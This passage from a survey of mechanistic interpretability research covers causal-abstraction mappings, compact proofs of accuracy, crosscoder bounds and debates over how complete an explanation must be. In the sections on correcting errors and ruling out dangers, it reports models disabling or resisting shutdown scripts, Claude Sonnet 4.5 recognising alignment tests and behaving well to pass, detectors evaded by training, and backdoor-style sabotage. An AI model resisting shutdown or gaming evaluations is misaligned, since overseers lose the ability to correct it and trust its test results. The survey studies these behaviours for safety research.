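They then tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the order in which the two names appeared. The flexible mapping reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Pythia-410M began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. The flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start of training, while rotations did well only once the model could do the task.

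Some attempts failed. An algorithm that had to carry a full copy of the first item stayed at around 50% accuracy with every type of mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a mapping that was too small. More importantly, a mapping trained on some names had low accuracy on others, apparently because it had learned about particular names instead of a general variable.

Researchers can respond by restricting the mapping. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. If it doesn't, a linear mapping may miss a variable that the network uses, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even their linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so a linear mapping may still compute part of the answer itself. Their experiments include two checks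 that would catch the worst cases. One tests the mapping on names or numbers it hasn't seen, and the other trains the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. If the mapping does just as well on the random network, its score is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

### Proving how often a network is right

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both depend on a sample of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead used an explanation to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs.

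Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and they all used the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 39s share the rest, so the network should still choose 40, but by a small margin.

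Running such a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million of them, proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. This takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, which Gross and colleagues count as the length of the proof. A proof of this kind would be impossibly long for a language model.

Knowing how the network works makes the proof shorter. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't shift the output toward a wrong answer more than the worst of them could alone. To check 10, 25, 40, 18, the proof only has to check inputs in which the 10s and 25s don't appear together, such as 10, 10, 40, 18 and 25, 25, 40, 18. If the network is right on all of those, it must be right on the original. The proof therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers also has hardly any effect, so the proof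 can use the worst order in each case without weakening the result much. This cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 4 million.

An even shorter proof relies on numbers well below the largest getting very little attention. It assumes that the head copies whichever of them would do the most harm, instead of checking them one by one. The table shows the accuracy that each proof guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks.

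| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantees get weaker because shorter proofs leave more unchecked, and the bound has to allow for the worst case in everything unchecked. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets every unexplained part to its most harmful value instead of to zero or an average. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends judging any mechanistic explanation by such proofs, since the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

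The last two rows differ because of how the proof combines parts. Suppose one part of the network adds 0 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another part adds 10 when it is even and 0 when it is odd. The lead is always 10. But taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it treats the same number as both even and odd. Gross and colleagues use knowledge of how the parts fit together to avoid much of this loss and get a better guarantee. Before taking worst cases, they move the second part's average contribution for each value of the shared number into the first part. In the example, the first part then always adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so the guaranteed lead is 10.

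The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation matches the network. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. In networks where this was closer to the truth, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy, although with a lot of scatter. A loose guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation has left something out.

### Why many small errors defeat a proof

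The head's attention scores come from a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues introduced little error when they simplified the product as a whole. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

Suppose an explanation has ten parts, and each can be off by up to 0.1. In the worst case, all ten errors have the same sign and total 1.0. If each error is instead independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the typical total is √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32. Now suppose the right answer leads by 0.5. A worst-case proof can't guarantee that the explanation gives the right answer, because the errors could total 1.0. But random errors would overturn the lead only about 5% of the time. With 100 parts, the worst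 case is 10 and the typical total is 1.0, so the gap grows with the size of the model.

Using the smaller figure requires the errors to be independent, and nobody has shown that they are. Parts of a network read the same residual stream, and an unusual input could push many errors in the same direction. A proof has to either rule this out or allow for it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a neural network don't build up. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

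They also list other limits. Their networks have no MLP layers, they did not find a much shorter way to check the copying step, and they learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks work.

### Proofs for larger explanations

Later researchers extended the method to networks that do some arithmetic. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to networks that learn group operations, which include modular addition. A more detailed explanation of these networks gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how an MLP layer does its part of modular addition, a step that Nanda and colleagues had described only by its results.

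In all of these cases, someone had to understand the network and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that a single set of features reconstructs a model's internal values at many layers. The proof goes through the model one layer at a time, using the rule

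error(l) ≤ K(l) × error(l−1) + new error(l)

K(l) is the largest factor by which layer l can enlarge any difference in its input. The new error is the difference between the real layer's output and the crosscoder's version of that output when both start from the crosscoder's version of the previous layer. The bound resembles the earlier formula for errors in a replacement model, but it can grow much faster than the real error because K(l) is set by the worst possible input.

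Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. An MLP neuron applies a non-linear function to the sum of its inputs, so treating each feature separately doesn't give their combined effect. The proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, that feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on average.

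The researchers therefore trained new crosscoders with a penalty for interactions. This raised the largest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's internal values. With one setting of the penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each middle-layer neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

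A stronger penalty raised the share to 80% and increased the reconstruction error by only 20%. In the middle layer, however, running the model on that reconstruction recovered only half as much of its performance as before. Features that are easier to add up can therefore describe the model worse, and the reconstruction error alone isn't enough to tell how much worse.

The researchers got meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but not for the whole model, where the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything. They hope a better way of dividing up the features will reduce these errors.

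### Explanations that agree with what each part does

Compact proofs measure how good an explanation is, but the researcher still has to choose which parts to explain. Gauderis and colleagues propose a general rule for making that choice, which they call compositional interpretability. They describe a model in two ways. One is a diagram of its parts and the connections between them. The other is the function that each part computes. If f is a part and f is its function, they require

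I_S(f) = I_C(f)

Here I_S explains a part from its place in the diagram, and I_C explains it from what it does. The mappings commute when both give the same result. If a head is labelled as counting open brackets but its behaviour shows that it doesn't, the results differ and the label isn't a valid explanation.

Many explanations can meet this condition, including useless ones such as "this part computes a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore look for the simplest explanation that stays within their tolerance for error. They measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the function of each part.

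Their example is a small classifier that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. Describing each number in a matrix takes 8 bits, and describing each part or connection takes 16. The classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe as a single matrix. A version with separate parts for animals and colours takes 1,824 bits, but the colour part still reads a value that the animal part also uses. Removing that connection separates the two tasks completely and shortens the description to 1,744 bits, without changing the classifier's behaviour.

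A shorter description isn't always easier for people to understand. According to Gauderis and colleagues, a new way of dividing a model is an improvement only if the bits it saves outweigh the added difficulty of interpretation. They prove that this condition always holds if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret. But that assumes researchers already know how to measure what people find easy, which is the hardest part of the problem.

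The framework also clarifies what existing methods can miss. Transcoders that imitate each layer separately can't capture a pattern that spans several layers. Methods that only have to match the whole model's output can capture such patterns, but a part of the explanation may not correspond to any part of the model. Gauderis and colleagues have done the calculations only for their small invented classifier and have not yet tested the framework on a trained network.

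## Deciding how complete an explanation has to be

Nobody can yet bound the error of an explanation of a whole language model, so anyone who uses such an explanation has to accept that part of the model remains unexplained. How much that matters depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They point out that for some goals, understanding a single feature or circuit is enough.

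An explanation of part of a network can rest on up to four claims: that it carries over from a small network, that what it describes causes a large share of the behaviour, that it is faithful, and that it can be combined with explanations of other parts. The first claim matters only to researchers who borrow an explanation from another model. How much the other three matter depends on what the explanation is used for.

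### Correcting one known error

To correct a known error, researchers need to find a cause they can change. They can then run the model again to see whether the error is gone. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

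The DeepMind team didn't have to look inside Gemini, because they only needed to know that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour, not how the model weighed them. Their remedy didn't fully transfer to other models, though. According to the team, the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

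A researcher who fixes a problem by editing the model instead of the prompt also needs a faithful account of what else the edited component does, because whatever the explanation leaves out can cause side effects. The GPT-2 head that lowers the correct name's score in the indirect-object task looks like a fault, but deleting it would make the model copy words by mistake elsewhere. Tests before and after the edit will reveal many such problems. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes the goal of tracing problems to their root causes and fixing them with precise edits, but says developers don't really have these abilities yet.

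### Detecting one internal state

Researchers often detect an internal state with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal values whether some concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed using values that have no effect on the model's output. This may not matter for an alarm, which only has to signal the state reliably wherever people will use it. People can use such an alarm without knowing how the rest of the model works.

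The remainder here is the cases that the detector misses. The DeepMind team give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. A detector's training data may also affect whether it can find a state at all. According to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one.

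A detector that is easier to interpret doesn't necessarily work better. The DeepMind team expected probes built from a few sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't.

Developers need a more complete explanation if they train the model against the detector, because this training rewards the model for hiding the state. The detector's output may stop correlating with the behaviour even though the behaviour continues. To know whether the detector still works, developers would need to know how the state causes the behaviour.

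### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Predicting a network's behaviour requires finding a mechanism that accounts for most of that behaviour and describing the mechanism faithfully. When an input activates several mechanisms, prediction also requires knowing how they combine.

Suppose an explanation gives the model's answer on every ordinary prompt but fails on a rare kind that makes up 1% of the test set. It scores 99% on that test set, but would score only 50% in a new setting where half the prompts are of that kind. How much the unexplained cases matter therefore depends on how common they become, which can't be determined from the original score. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task but approximate the model poorly on individual prompts.

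A narrower prediction requires a less complete explanation. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply. Researchers can test this without being able to predict which requests the unmodified model will refuse.

### Ruling out a dangerous behaviour

Ruling out a behaviour is much harder, because the claim covers every input. A researcher who wants to show that no prompt can make a model sabotage its user's code needs explanations that are faithful on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. These explanations must also combine into an accurate explanation of the whole model, since sabotage could result from parts that are each harmless alone. Even if the researcher has explained 99% of the model, the mechanism that causes sabotage in response to one secret phrase could be in the other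 1%.

In the other three uses, the unexplained part of the model causes mistakes that people can often notice and count. Here it can leave the conclusion unsupported. Finding a dangerous mechanism is good evidence of danger, but when much of the model is unexplained, such a mechanism could be in the part nobody understands, so failing to find one is weak evidence of safety.

Testing a model's behaviour is no substitute for understanding how it works. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

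Neel Nanda of DeepMind now doubts that interpretability can provide this kind of assurance. In the introduction to an interview with him, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

### The case for a full description

Some researchers still aim to explain a network completely. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic describe the hope of reading a network the way people read a computer program. A program has one description that applies to every input. Weights are the natural place to look for an equivalent because they stay the same in every context. Anthropic's attribution graphs explain only one prompt at a time, and they often fail to do so.

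Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, gives two arguments for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The first compares a model to faulty software. A programmer can add commands that print a few values, run the program and guess what went wrong, but each run yields little information and can mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state as it runs, so the programmer quickly discovers wrong assumptions. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way when its behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example about whether it is scheming.

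Gao's other argument is about future systems, which he expects to be very different from current ones. People who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it, while those who know only that it works may get no warning before it fails.

His best evidence is the progress since 2022. The circuit for the indirect-object task had 26 whole attention heads of 64 channels each, while the circuits in sparse models explain behaviours he considers roughly as complex with only about half a dozen channels and neurons. He hopes the field will eventually produce a fully readable model as capable as GPT-1, and that studying it will show how to build a readable GPT-2. Gao and colleagues say that fully interpreting a model at the level of GPT-3 could greatly help to develop a general theory of cognition.

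But Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much less interpretable than the ones in the circuits. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests.

The best reply is in the first comment on Gao's post. The world is detailed, and models inherit much of that detail, so nobody could hold a complete explanation in mind. Perhaps a person could look up only the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. They could settle for a convincing argument instead of a proof, but self-repair and attention heads that lower the right answer's score make even that hard. The commenter doubts that an approach with this weaker standard would still differ from the pragmatic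 one.

Turner and colleagues' own 2026 results partly support this reply, because even their one-layer model needed far more helpful virtual weights than it had parameters.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

The DeepMind team once aimed to reverse engineer networks completely too. They now recommend choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should indicate whether a method will help with the real goal. They also recommend trying simple methods first.

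Their main example is the follow-up to the tests of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a direction they could add to or subtract from the model's internal values. When they subtracted it, the model became less aware that it was being tested and behaved badly about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had spent years developing them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to argue that researchers should ground their work in tasks like this one.

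The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found the results disappointing. They often measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's internal values, but afterwards they couldn't say how small the error had to be for any practical purpose. They learned more from trying to use the features in practical tasks. The autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected features inside a model, such as ones that distinguish people the model has information about from people it doesn't, but less useful when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

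The team thinks a network contains some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics, which also affect its performance. They also think interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the tail. Larger autoencoders keep recovering new concepts from what smaller ones left as error, which suggests that the error isn't just interference from superposition.

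This is a good argument for partial explanations when the goal is to correct or detect something. It is weaker when the goal is to rule something out, because a dangerous response to a rare input could be in the tail. Partial understanding also makes the Sonnet result harder to interpret. The team point out that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about the vector.

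*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, objects that the metric will replace understanding as the goal. It argues that studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results are judged against simpler methods that don't require it, so work that scores well survives even if it explains nothing. The DeepMind team would answer that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But the team admit that some of the successful searches came close to a sophisticated text search, because the investigators had training data that included obviously suspicious documents.

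Another reply to the team's post is that the most important scientific discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its eventual uses. The team accept that this might be true, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. But they think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

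### Starting from higher-level patterns

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the bottom-up approach is probably mistaken in principle. They describe neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak nonlinear connections. They see no more reason to explain a model by tracking its neurons than to predict the weather by tracking molecules, which meteorologists don't do.

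They also doubt that a model so large can have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a compression of at least a billion to one. If that were possible, they say, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. A compressed explanation will also leave out rare cases that follow no simple rule, and the risks are often in those cases.

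The essay's strongest evidence is a list of findings that did not hold up. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another dataset. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens those patterns to change properties such as honesty. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports them on this point, since a steering vector is this kind of tool. They also argue that individual components can't matter much, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. But later layers can compensate for a missing one, as in the Hydra effect, so a small effect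 doesn't show that the removed layer was unimportant or impossible to explain.

The argument from size also has a weakness. An operating system's source code doesn't fit in a paragraph, but engineers can still read the part they need because the parts interact in limited ways. A network may be understandable in the same way if its parts also interact in limited ways, and we can't determine that from its size alone. Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hypothesize in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

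Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that interpretability has had almost no returns seems too strong. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts replies that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and that causal abstraction improved methods for steering language models. These are real uses, but they don't show that anyone can explain a whole model.

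### What the bottom-up programme lacks

Sharkey and colleagues, who include Nanda and several Anthropic researchers, want the bottom-up programme to succeed, so their list of gaps is harder to dismiss as hostility to the approach.

The most basic gap is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend heavily on its training data. In GPT-2 small, replacing internal values with autoencoder reconstructions lowered performance by 10% when the autoencoders were trained for the specific task and by 40% when they were trained on the full range of text.

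Descriptions of features are also unreliable. Researchers can often find a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Sharkey and colleagues say that the field has too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. They also worry about "streetlight interpretability", the habit of studying behaviours that look easy to explain. Success with those behaviours gives a misleading idea of how hard others will be to explain.

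The effort to understand a neural network through its parts may fail even if researchers learn to divide networks correctly, because the parts could be too complex or too numerous to use.

Gao answers that the field can make progress without perfect definitions, just as AI developers have made progress without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence. Sharkey and colleagues partly agree, saying that even confused concepts can be useful. Their highest standard for validating an explanation is to use it on a real task and do at least as well as other methods. The DeepMind team recommends something similar.

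### Facts and priorities

This disagreement is partly about facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that explanations of small parts can add up to an explanation of a large model, while Turner and colleagues think they might if researchers find the right units. Experiments can help decide this, for example by measuring how strongly parts interact or testing whether better units reduce the number of connections needed.

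The DeepMind team and Gao also disagree about what the first truly dangerous AI systems will look like. The team expect that, if advanced AI arrives soon, these systems will be fairly similar to current language models, so methods that work now should remain useful. If Gao is right that they will be very different, general knowledge of how networks work is more valuable. But that knowledge still has to transfer to new systems, and the team say that much of what interpretability researchers produce does not. They are wary of studying toy models and GPT-2 small for the same reason, because the quirks of these models may not appear in the most advanced ones.

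Researchers who agreed on all of these facts could still have different priorities. The DeepMind team want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they especially value results within two to five years in case advanced AI arrives that soon. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. Neither position implies that everyone should work on the same thing. The DeepMind team call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several, and Gao's critic in the comments wants most of the ambitious projects to continue.
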